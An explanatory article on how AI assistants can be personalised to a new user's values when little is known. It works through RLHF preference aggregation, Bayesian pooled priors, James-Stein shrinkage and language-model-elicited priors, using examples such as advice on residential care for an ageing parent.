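# Aligning AI assistants to individual users' values when almost nothing is known about them

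## What is the problem of serving a user the assistant has never met?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude serves people who hold different values, and when someone starts a first conversation, it has no record of what that person finds important. Researchers call this a cold start. The term is also used for recommender systems, the software that suggests films and products, when they must show something to a customer who has not yet bought or rated anything. For an assistant, the problem arises whenever a question has no single correct answer and good advice depends on who is asking.

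Suppose a new user asks an assistant whether to move an ageing parent into residential care. The message mentions the parent's age and two recent falls, but gives no sign of what matters most to the user. Assume, for illustration, that 80% of the people who might send this message would put the parent's safety first and 20% the parent's independence. An answer that recommends the move and explains how to choose a home suits the larger group. The smaller group would do better with advice to keep the parent at home with grab rails, an alarm and a visiting carer. Both answers can be accurate and well argued, but the assistant can't tell from the message which one this user needs.

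Questions like this make up a small share of what people type into chatbots. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and used a language model to sort them. The model classed 92 as requests for personal advice and identified conflicts between central values in 23 of those. That is about one in 430 opening messages, or a quarter of the advice requests. Because there were only 92 advice requests, the quarter could be anywhere from 17% to 35%. The count leaves out conflicts that arise later in a conversation or within a practical task, so the true rate is probably higher.

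### How other people's choices shape the answer

An assistant's default answers depend heavily on choices other people made during its training. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which alone does not make it helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known remedy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 other prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the first model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the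 first model to raise its scores.

The approach predates chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now one stage among several, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that many teams now use comparisons from AI models instead of people for the same purpose.

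To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(a)$ for the score of answer $a$. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is chosen, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

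If annotators from the illustrative population compare the two answers about the parent, four comparisons in five favour the safety answer. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is therefore the one that gives 80%, which is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if everybody put safety first but picked the wrong answer one time in five through haste or confusion. The fitted scores cannot distinguish these two populations, and the formula is usually read as describing the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth.

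The problem arises because the reward model's input is only a prompt and an answer, with no information about the annotator who made the comparison or the user who will later read the reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who prefer other content to details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Income affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input, so the model learns one low score for grant information and applies it to everybody. They also prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks many candidate answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn rival.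 This ranking doesn't account for how much the choice matters to each person.

Later training can then widen a modest lead. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the finished model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer about the parent, $\beta = 1$ yields a split of 4 to 1, the same as the population. With $\beta = 3$ the split is 64 to 1, so nearly everyone receives the safety answer, a majority default that doesn't suit one user in five.

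Real pipelines often discard the disagreement even earlier, before any fitting starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments keep only the majority vote when several people judge a pair, so the 20% have no effect on the model. InstructGPT's team hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money usually had only one of them label each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligned the model to a specific group of people, and that no training could align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

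### Many value systems, or one person

Researchers have responded with two aims that are easy to confuse. Pluralistic alignment means building a system that can serve many different value systems, while personalised alignment means adapting a system to one person.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, which lead to different answers to the care question. Under Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion, the assistant presents every reasonable answer, so the user reads the case for the care home and the case for staying put. A steerable assistant answers faithfully from a given perspective. A distributionally pluralistic assistant matches the distribution of answers in the population, so it recommends the move in 80% of conversations and staying put in the other 20%.

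That last form is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it is a poor way to advise individuals. The draw doesn't depend on who is asking, so an answer fits its reader with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, whereas always recommending the move would fit 80% of readers. Here, representing a population fairly conflicts with serving its members well.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation with the steerable form because it steers the model to a particular user's values. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the shared reward $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with $r(x, y, u)$, where $u$ stands for the user, so that the reward can depend on who is asking. At a cold start, though, the assistant has no information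 about $u$. Even if it could write an excellent independence-first answer on request, it would still have to find out that this user wants one. The shortage continues after the first conversation, since Xie and colleagues observe that one person's feedback is frequently too sparse to learn from. Methods therefore also draw on feedback from people with similar preferences.

### Prior, posterior and one update

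When $u$ is missing, an assistant can instead use a belief, which is a probability for each set of values the user might hold. The prior is the belief before the user has given any evidence, and the posterior is the belief after. In the care example, the prior is 0.8 for safety first and 0.2 for independence first. This is a pooled prior because it comes from other people's preferences.

Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. For values $v$ and evidence $e$,

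$$P(v \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid v)\,P(v)}{\sum_{v'} P(e \mid v')\,P(v')}$$

Suppose the user writes again and adds that the parent has lived in the same house for forty years. Suppose also that 60% of independence-first users would mention something of the kind, against 20% of safety-first users. The posterior probability that this user puts independence first is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 0.43$$

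The remark more than doubles the probability that the user puts independence first, from 20% to 43%, but safety first is still the better guess. The prior odds from the population are 4 to 1 for safety, and the remark is 3 to 1 evidence for independence, so the combined odds are 4 to 3 for safety. A second remark, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability of independence to 69%. If the prior had been even, the first remark alone would have raised it to 75%.

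When an assistant has little evidence about a user, its conclusions depend mostly on its prior, and an error in the prior lasts until the user has said enough to outweigh it. The 60% and the 20% also describe other people, so the assistant has to learn how safety-first and independence-first users tend to write before it can infer anything from this user's remark.

A realistic belief about a user covers a whole preference profile rather than a single either-or choice. The profile lists what the user wants on each dimension of an answer, including the dimensions the user does not care about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to whole profiles in a system named CAPE, so a reply about one dimension also changes the belief about the others.

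### What "almost nothing" covers

In the most extreme case, the assistant has no history with the user, so every choice that it or its developers make before the user's first message is based only on what is known about users in general. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) note in *PrefDisco*, a benchmark of personalisation without history, that privacy constraints can also leave an assistant in this position with a returning user.

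An assistant that knows a few demographic facts about the user, such as age and country, is slightly better off. It can base its guesses on a narrower group than the whole population, but members of that group can still disagree about their parents.

The assistant also has the user's single message. The care question shows that the user has an ageing parent and is worried enough to ask, and its wording may slightly favour one answer. For most first answers, the assistant has only this to go on.

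In a cold start, the assistant has at most a handful of the user's answers to questions. Both the PrefDisco benchmark and the CAPE experiments stop at five. An assistant can learn less from five answers than one might expect. In the CAPE experiments, each task had 15 candidate dimensions, and a typical simulated user cared about only two to four of them, so questions picked at random were mostly about dimensions the user didn't care about.

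The problem can also arise with a long-time user. Someone may have used an assistant for two years to debug code and plan holidays. The assistant would then have good evidence that this person likes short answers and dislikes flying, but none about how they would weigh a parent's safety against independence. More generally, Bose and colleagues point out that a cold start recurs whenever a task depends on preferences that did not come up in earlier interactions.

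*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 3,820 conversations in which the user reveals preferences and then makes a request that those preferences do not cover. A small language model with no special training scored 70.8% on the standard version of the benchmark, where the history contains the information needed, and 34.7% on the new version. The paper's own system, trained partly on conversations of the new kind, scored 87.5% and 68.4%. The drop does not measure the effect of missing information alone, because the new version also tests a different skill, noticing the gap and asking about it. It does suggest that a model with plenty of history can easily overlook that the history is about something else.

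A user's preferences can also change with the situation. Li and colleagues imagine a user who asks the same medical question twice. She wants precise terminology when she is revising for an exam, but plain words when she is facing an emergency of her own. What the assistant learned from the first conversation would mislead it in the second.

### Values and presentation preferences

Her two requests differ in how she wants the answer written. The care question turns on something else. Values are what a person holds important in deciding what to do. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take their account from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists 19 of them, among them security, self-direction, tradition and achievement. None is good or bad in itself on this account; people differ in how they rank them, and the ranking is fairly stable from one situation to the next. (In the technical literature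 on reinforcement learning, as Lambert warns, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward. That sense plays no part here.)

Presentation preferences concern features such as length, tone, jargon and the use of examples. They can vary independently of a user's values. A user who puts a parent's safety first may want three blunt sentences or a gentle page and a half, and so may a user who puts the parent's independence first. One question about a parent can therefore have four different good answers. The distinction between values and presentation is not perfectly sharp. Li and colleagues argue that adapting an explanation to its reader can change the reasoning as well as the wording, for instance by keeping calculus out of a solution meant for a beginner. They still describe their benchmark as a test of communication preferences rather than content preferences.

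Most experiments with new users measure presentation preferences, such as how someone likes an explanation written. Learning these quickly doesn't show that a method can also learn a user's values, such as whether they would put a parent's safety before independence. The harm from a wrong guess may also differ, because a reader notices an unwelcome tone at once, while advice based on someone else's values can seem sound to the person who follows it.

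## How should a prior pooled across other people be set?

In the care example the prior was a single number, an 80% chance that the user puts the parent's safety first. Real preferences are seldom that simple, because people care about safety to different degrees and their views on it often correlate with their views on other matters. Statisticians usually describe this with a hierarchical Bayes model, which has one level for the population and another for the individuals in it.

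### The typical person and the variation around them

Suppose $K$ preferences could matter to an answer, and write person $i$'s positions on them as a list of numbers, $\theta_i$. In the care example, one number might be how strongly the person favours independence over safety, and another how much medical risk they would accept on the parent's behalf. The upper level of the model treats each person as a random draw from a bell curve in $K$ dimensions:

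$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The mean $\mu$ describes the typical person. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measure how much people vary on each preference, and the other entries show which preferences go together. The lower level treats each of a person's answers or choices as a noisy reading of their positions $\theta_i$, because people misread questions, answer in a hurry or choose for reasons the model leaves out. Developers fit both levels at once to the choices of earlier users, and every new user then starts from the fitted $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

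Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, fitted models of this kind to seven datasets of consumer choices, such as how Londoners travel and which credit card or six-pack of beer people would pick. Before a test user had made any choices, the fitted prior's predictions were 11 to 50 percentage points more accurate than those of a prior centred on indifference. For the London trips, accuracy rose from 22% to 71%. The method requires that the earlier users' preferences come from the same population as the new user's, and that the earlier users performed a comparable task. A shop can often meet the second condition, but an assistant that gives advice may not, because there are few records of people facing the care question.

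The mean and the covariance do different work. Before there is any evidence, the first answer depends almost entirely on the mean. The covariance matters once the user has answered something. If the user's answer about preference 1 is $y_1$, with noise variance $s^2$, the estimate of any preference $k$ moves by

$$\frac{\Sigma_{k1}}{\Sigma_{11} + s^2}\,(y_1 - \mu_1)$$

Suppose preference 1 is tolerance of medical risk, and that it and the preference for independence each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. A user answers a question about risk, with noise variance 1, and the answer is 2 units above average. The estimate of their risk tolerance rises by 1, and the estimate of their preference for independence rises by 0.6, although the assistant never asked about it. The answer also changes the estimate of every other preference whose covariance with risk tolerance isn't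 zero.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the prior's mean and covariance separately. They took a prior whose mean came from a language model and gave it the covariance fitted to real users. This changed accuracy before a user's first choice by at most 2 percentage points on any dataset, but on six of the seven datasets accuracy then rose faster as the user made choices.

The CAPE experiments, which used simulated users and presentation preferences, point the same way. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations from their model, it performed about the same as the population average however many questions it asked. Each answer then informed only the preference it was about, whereas with the correlations, a user's dislike of a conversational tone also counted as evidence that the user wanted formal definitions.

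A covariance matrix is harder to estimate than a mean because it has more entries. With 15 preferences, the mean has 15 entries and the covariance matrix has 120 distinct ones. In a small sample, the estimated variance will by chance be too large in some directions and too small in others. *Multivariate Empirical Bayes and Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (Efron and Morris, 1974) corrects for this by pulling these variances towards a central value. Another approach, used in low-rank reward models, is to assume that a few underlying factors drive all the preferences.

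### How much one person's evidence should count

For a single preference, the arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full. Let $A$ be the variance between people, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance of one observation, and $\bar y$ the average of $n$ observations of this user. The estimate moves some fraction $w$ of the way from the population mean to the user's own average:

$$\hat\theta = \mu + w(\bar y - \mu)$$

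With $w = 1$ there is no pooling, and the assistant relies on this user's evidence alone. With $w = 0$ it ignores the user and gives everyone the answer for the typical person. In between, the estimate misses a fraction $1-w$ of the user's true distance from the mean and takes in a fraction $w$ of the noise. Averaged over the population, the squared error is therefore

$$(1-w)^2 A + w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

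Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best fraction:

$$w = \frac{A}{A + \sigma^2/n}$$

Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, uses Bayes' rule to derive the same weight for a single observation. The weight is small when people are alike or the evidence is poor, which pulls the estimate towards the mean. This pull is called shrinkage.

If the between-person variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, a single observation gets a weight of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the pooled mean towards what the user seems to want. The average squared error is 4 without pooling and $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$ with shrinkage. Most of this improvement comes from the pooled mean, which would give an error of 1 even if the assistant ignored the observation.

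### Who pays for the improvement

These are averages over the population. For a user who stands $d$ standard deviations from the mean, the expected squared error in the same example is

$$0.64\,d^2 + 0.16$$

For a perfectly typical user that is 0.16, which is excellent. It passes 4, the error without pooling, when $d$ exceeds $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. At 3 standard deviations it is 5.92, so the assistant would have served this user better if it had never heard of anyone else. In general the break-even distance is $\sqrt{2 + \sigma^2/(nA)}$ standard deviations, and it changes as evidence comes in:

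| Observations of the user | Weight on the user's evidence | Average error, no pooling | Average error, shrinkage | Break-even distance (standard deviations) | Users beyond it | Error at 3 standard deviations, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.45 | 1.4% | 5.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 8.3% | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 13.4% | 0.52 |

With one observation per user, pooling hurts very few people, because a single noisy reading is a poor guide on its own. With 16 observations, pooling hurts more than one user in eight, but only slightly. The serious errors occur for unusual users in the first few exchanges.

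Complete pooling, in which the assistant ignores a user's one observation, would be slightly better for about half of all users, those within two-thirds of a standard deviation of the mean. For them, the observation contains more noise than information about how they differ from the average. Users further from the mean benefit from even a noisy observation.

### A guarantee for the group

So far the mean and the variance between people have been known. In practice developers have to estimate them from the same noisy evidence, and it isn't obvious that shrinkage still helps. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein settled the question in 1961. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, considered $p$ unknown quantities, each observed once with noise variance 1. Their estimate of the quantity behind observation $y_i$ is

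$$\left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\sum_j y_j^2}\right) y_i$$

This estimator pulls every observation towards zero, though any other fixed point would also work. If the observations lie far from the chosen point, the sum in the denominator is large and the estimator hardly shrinks them. James and Stein proved that with three or more quantities, its total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw observations, whatever the true values are. If all the true values are zero, the total expected error is 2 instead of $p$, and it rises towards $p$ as they move away from zero.

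The proof doesn't assume that the quantities follow a bell curve, or even that they are related. A version that shrinks towards the group's own average needs at least four quantities. Efron's 2010 chapter shows that, for ten people with a between-person variance equal to the noise variance, having to estimate the between-person variance raises the average error by only 20%.

In the standard demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used 18 baseball players' batting averages over their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Shrinking each player's early average towards the group average cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

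The theorem covers only the total error, though. In a simulation in Efron's 2010 chapter, nine of ten true values lay between about −0.8 and 1.9, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and gave a better estimate for each of the nine, but the error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris (1975) note that in a group of $k$ people, pooling can multiply one person's expected error by about $k/4$. In a case like this, a developer who tracks average satisfaction across users would see a clear improvement but would not see that the tenth user was worse off.

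### Capping the pull

Efron and Morris (1971) looked for rules that avoid large errors for people far from the prior mean and still do well for everyone else. Their limited translation estimator shrinks each person's estimate toward the prior mean, but never moves it more than a set distance from what that person's own evidence suggests.

In the worked example with one observation, a natural cap is one standard deviation of the noise, or 2 units. For a user 3 standard deviations from the mean, the cap lowers the expected error from 5.92 to about 4.5. At 5 standard deviations, the uncapped error is about 16, but the capped error stays below 8 at any distance. The cap also raises the average error over the whole population from 0.8 to about 1.17, which loses some 12% of the improvement from pooling.

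The figures for the baseball data are similar. In Efron and Morris (1975), one version of the cap reduced the largest expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the savings. Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, started the season batting .400. Full shrinkage predicted .290 for him and the capped rule predicted .351. He then hit .346.

But the same cap increased the largest prediction error, which was for Thurman Munson. He hit .178 in his first 45 attempts and .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicted .244, while the capped rule predicted .218 because it stayed closer to his early average. Nobody could tell from 45 attempts that Clemente was a real outlier and that Munson had just been unlucky. Efron and Morris could expect the cap to help Clemente only because they knew his record from other years.

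Choosing how tight to make the cap therefore means deciding how much average accuracy to give up to protect unusual people, and statistics can't settle that. Because the cap ties the estimate to the user's own evidence, it also gives minority users no protection at a cold start, when they haven't yet supplied any.

### One curve or several types

A bell curve has a single peak at the mean, but people's opinions may cluster around two points. If half the population is at 2 and half at 8 on a 0-to-10 scale for the trade-off between independence and safety, the fitted curve peaks at 5, a position nobody holds. An assistant that wrote its first answer for someone at 5 might recommend a compromise that neither group wants, such as a few nights a week in a care home.

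A mixture prior describes the population as several types, here one at 2 and one at 8, each with its own probability. Its average before any evidence is also 5, so switching to this prior isn't enough to determine the answer. But it shows that the choice is between an answer for people at 2 and one for people at 8.

The two priors also respond differently to evidence. Suppose the first observation of the user is 7, with a noise variance of 4. Under the bell curve, whose variance is 9, the weight on the observation is $9/13$ and the estimate becomes 6.4, which is still a position nobody holds. Under the mixture, an observation of 7 is about 20 times as likely from someone at 8 as from someone at 2, so the probability that the user is at 8 rises from 50% to 95%.

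The shape of the prior matters even more when the second group is small. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) compared the two approaches on measurements of 6,033 genes from prostate cancer patients and healthy controls. The James–Stein rule multiplied every measurement by 0.224, so a gene measured at 4 was estimated at 0.90. A more flexible method that learned the shape of the distribution from the data estimated the same gene at 2.56. Efron's fitted prior put 82.5% of the genes at exactly zero and spread the rest widely. A single bell curve has one width for both groups, too wide for the first and too narrow for the second. The flexible method shrinks small measurements almost to zero and large ones much less.

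The same could hold for people. If most users agree closely on some question and a distinct minority doesn't, an assistant whose prior has the right shape would need much less evidence to recognise a minority user than one whose prior is a bell curve. But a developer has to find that shape in the data first. Efron could see it because he had thousands of cases, and he writes that there would be little hope of seeing it with 20 or so.

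In the CAPE experiments, Bose and colleagues compared a mixture of user types with a linear model with bell-curve uncertainty, and the linear model did better on all four datasets. Part of the reason may be that they had only 50 simulated users per problem, and a mixture needs a separate set of probabilities for every type. Preferences about tone and detail may also vary more smoothly than views on contested moral questions do. The result is a good reason to start with the linear model when the pool is small, but it isn't evidence that people's values follow a single bell curve.

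### How wide the prior should be

The weight formula can also be written as

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/A}$$

In this form, the prior has as much weight as $\sigma^2/A$ observations of the user. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 4 and the between-person variance $A$ is 1, the user's own evidence and the population mean have equal weight after four observations.

To set the width, developers have to estimate $A$, and the spread in people's answers overstates it. In the worked example, single answers from many people would have a variance of 5, of which 4 is noise and only 1 is real disagreement. To separate the two, developers need several observations of the same person, because differences between one person's answers to the same question can only be noise. They can't do this with a dataset that doesn't record who made each comparison, which is why the fitted scores in the earlier example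 couldn't show whether people disagreed or made mistakes.

A prior that is too narrow does different harm from one that is too wide. Suppose a developer sets the between-person variance at 0.04 when it is really 1. The prior then has the weight of 100 observations when it should have the weight of four. This makes little difference at first. After one observation the average error is 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the correct prior. After 16 observations it is 0.75 when it should be 0.20. For a user 3 standard deviations from the mean, the error after those 16 observations is 6.7 when it should be 0.52, so the assistant is still giving that user answers suited to someone else.

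Unlike an over-confident prior, one that is too wide does badly at first and well later. If the developer sets the variance at 25, the average error is 2.99 after one observation but 0.25 after 16, which is close to the best possible. A test of first answers alone would therefore favour the over-confident prior, and only a longer test would show its weakness.

Arcanjo and colleagues found that a prior can be too narrow for predictions to improve much as choices are observed. They studied choices between trains, cars and a proposed high-speed line in Switzerland, and tried setting the prior's width from a language model's stated uncertainty. Predictions barely improved as choices came in, and the ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before predictions improved at a normal rate. In another version, they set the width from how much eight of the model's answers differed. That prior was more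 accurate than one of ordinary width before the first choice, but after six observed choices it gave the option a traveller actually picked a typical probability of 47%, compared with 54% for the wider prior.

A prior fitted to real survey data can also be over-confident if the data cover too few people. In the dataset of Chinese car buyers, priors fitted to fewer than about six people were badly over-confident. This happens because a fitted variance is itself an estimate, and treating it as exact leaves out part of the uncertainty. Efron's 2010 chapter gives a correction that widens the interval more for people further from the mean, and less when the pool is larger. For a pool of 17 similar to the baseball players, and a person whose reading is 3 noise standard deviations from the mean, the corrected interval is about twice as wide as the uncorrected one. A developer who skips the correction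 with a small pool will therefore be most over-confident about the most unusual people.

### Who is in the pool

All of this assumes that the pool resembles the people the assistant will serve. If it doesn't, the mean is wrong for everybody. In the worked example with one observation, a mean off by 1 unit raises the average squared error from 0.80 to 1.44. A larger sample from the same source only estimates the wrong mean more precisely.

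The choice of whom to ask can bias the prior. Suppose 80% of users put the parent's safety first, but 90% of a small group of contractors like InstructGPT's do. Using the contractors' answers makes the prior odds 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The user's remark about forty years in the same house then raises the probability that they put independence first to 25% rather than 43%.

Bias can also enter through who chooses to respond. Many services learn from users' ratings of answers, but most users never rate any. If 10% of safety-first users rate answers and 5% of independence-first users do, safety-first users make up 89% of the raters although they are only 80% of the population. A service can introduce this bias without intending to, and it can't detect the bias from the ratings alone.

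Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less often. For this to work, they need to know how large each group is, and the people in it who respond must be similar to those who don't. Group sizes are easier to find for age or country than for values, since censuses don't record how many people put independence first.

Even with an accurate sample, a developer has to decide which other people to compare a user with. Efron's 2010 chapter raises this question for every method of this kind. Clemente was an outlier among 18 ordinary players, but in a pool of the league's best hitters, the same shrinkage would have added little error to his estimate. A narrower pool fits its members better but contains fewer people, so its mean and variance are less certain.

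A pooled prior can leave out rare preferences. Bose and colleagues removed from their data any dimension that fewer than three simulated users cared about, because so few cases can't support a reliable estimate. This is statistically sound, but the prior then can't help a user who cares about one of those dimensions, and the system has no question to ask about it. Bose and colleagues also warn that correlations learned from a population can carry its social biases into the system's guesses.

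## Can a language model or a few demographic facts supply the prior?

A new service has no earlier users to fit a prior to, but its developer has two easy substitutes. The developer can ask a language model to guess what a typical user would want, since these models are trained on a great deal of text about how people choose. The user may also have disclosed a few facts, such as age or country, that could improve the guess.

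### Turning a guess into a prior

Arcanjo and colleagues designed Agentic-Priors for the case where no survey of similar users exists. They used priors fitted to earlier users' choices only as a benchmark. Their choice model scores each option, and each feature has a coefficient, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the score. A language model has little basis for stating coefficients directly, because they have no natural units. Nothing in its training text settles whether an extra minute on a train should lower the score by 0.01 points or 10. But plenty of text discusses what people will pay to save an hour, so the method prompts the language model for trade-offs in money and converts the answers into coefficients.

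For the Swiss survey, which included a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro, the prompt describes one traveller in a line or two, for instance a woman aged 39 to 54 on a middle income who commutes in second class. The model then has to estimate three numbers: how many francs she would pay to save an hour, how much extra she would pay to take the train instead of Swissmetro if journey time and price were equal, and how much extra she would pay to take the car instead of Swissmetro on the same terms.

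Suppose the language model answers 30 francs an hour, and −10 francs for the train, meaning that she would pay 10 francs to avoid it. The first answer makes a minute of travel as bad as half a franc:

$$\beta_{\text{cost}} = -1, \qquad \beta_{\text{time}} = -\frac{30}{60} = -0.5$$

These numbers determine how time trades against money, but not how strongly either one affects choices. To set that strength, the method divides every coefficient by the standard deviation of prices in the survey, so a price difference of one standard deviation changes the score by 1. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 francs, the train takes 180 minutes and costs 60 francs, and Swissmetro takes 90 minutes and costs 90 francs. In money terms, the train costs her $60 + 90 + 10 = 160$ francs and Swissmetro $90 + 45 = 135$. The difference of 25 francs becomes a score difference of 0.5, which the logistic formula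 used for reward models converts to a 62% chance that she picks Swissmetro.

The converted answers supply only the prior's mean. For the spread, Arcanjo and colleagues gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, with no correlations. The ranges the language model stated had proved far too narrow.

Bayes' rule then updates the estimate based on the traveller's choice. The probability that she picks the train is 38% under the language model's numbers, but 52% if she values an hour at only 10 francs. If she picks the train, her choice therefore favours the lower value of time by about 1.4 to 1, and the estimate moves toward it.

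Some choices have no price attached. For credit-card offers whose exact terms are withheld from the public data, the language model instead rated each feature from −100 to 100. A developer could try something similar for the care question by asking what extra yearly risk of a serious fall a typical son or daughter would accept so that a parent could stay at home. None of the seven datasets contains a trade-off like this, since they all concern consumer choices, where there is plenty of published research on what people will pay.

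### How good the guesses were

Each prior predicted the choices of 100 test users from each dataset, without data on any of those users' choices. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Indifferent prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with user facts | Fitted to earlier users | Fitted, with user facts |
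|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| US car buyers | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Chinese car buyers | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

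With facts about the user, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on indifference. The largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since the indifferent prior did worse on the Swiss and London data than random guessing, which would have been right 35% and 25% of the time, respectively.

To express the gain as a number of surveyed people, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted priors to random surveys of increasing size and looked for the size at which the survey overtook the language model. They compared the priors on accuracy and on log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the prediction gave to the option the person chose. Unlike accuracy, log-loss penalizes a mistake more when the prediction was confident. On log-loss, the language model's prior did as well as a survey of between about 6 and 40 people. On accuracy,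 it matched a survey of at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was about 65 but very uncertain.

With 25 or more respondents, the survey estimated the typical person at least as well as the language model did on all seven datasets. Each respondent made only 6 to 17 choices, so a developer who can pay 50 people to answer a dozen questions will usually get a better estimate than one who asks a language model.

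For Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior was right 44% of the time, against 36% for the indifferent prior, but its log-loss was slightly worse (1.15 against 1.10) because it gave too little probability to the cars people chose when its top guess was wrong. With 100 test users, the difference in log-loss could easily be chance. An older model, Gemma-3-12B, failed more clearly. It gave implausibly large sums of money for the Swiss travellers and US car buyers, and its log-loss was worse than the indifferent prior's on both. Six other models came close to Qwen3-32B in accuracy.

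### Asking for the whole prior, or skipping it

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asked language models directly for each coefficient's mean and standard deviation. It used 100 different wordings of the request and combined the 100 resulting normal distributions into one mixture prior. The main test predicted urinary tract infections from home sensors in a group of 78 people with dementia. The elicited prior reached its best accuracy with about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than a prior with no information. The data were private, so the language models could not have memorised them. The Agentic-Priors tests used public datasets, so Qwen3-32B may have been trained on analyses of them.

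When Arcanjo and colleagues adapted AutoElicit to consumer choices, it did better than their own method on the Swiss data but worse on London trips, electric cars and beer. The difference was starker in log-loss, where AutoElicit's predictions were worse than those of the indifferent prior on six of the seven datasets. A prior like that can do more harm than having none, because an assistant would act on it with confidence.

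An assistant could also do without an explicit prior if the developer put the user's facts and past choices into the prompt and let the language model predict the next choice, which is close to what chatbots do already. In the same tests, this was less accurate than using an explicit prior on six of the seven datasets before the first choice, though clearly so on only two. As choices came in, it fell further behind on four of them, by up to 17 points. A possible reason is that language models don't reliably follow Bayes' rule when they update. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions changed as the rule required after it read examples from a diabetes dataset, but not after it read examples from one about heart disease. Current models are much stronger than the ones in either study and may update more reliably. Even so, a developer can inspect and widen an explicit prior,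 which is an advantage over prompting alone.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the person

Averaged over the seven datasets in the accuracy table, giving the language model only a description of the task raised accuracy from 36% to 52%. Adding facts about the user raised it to 55%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model's general knowledge about the choice, such as what an hour is worth to Swiss travellers.

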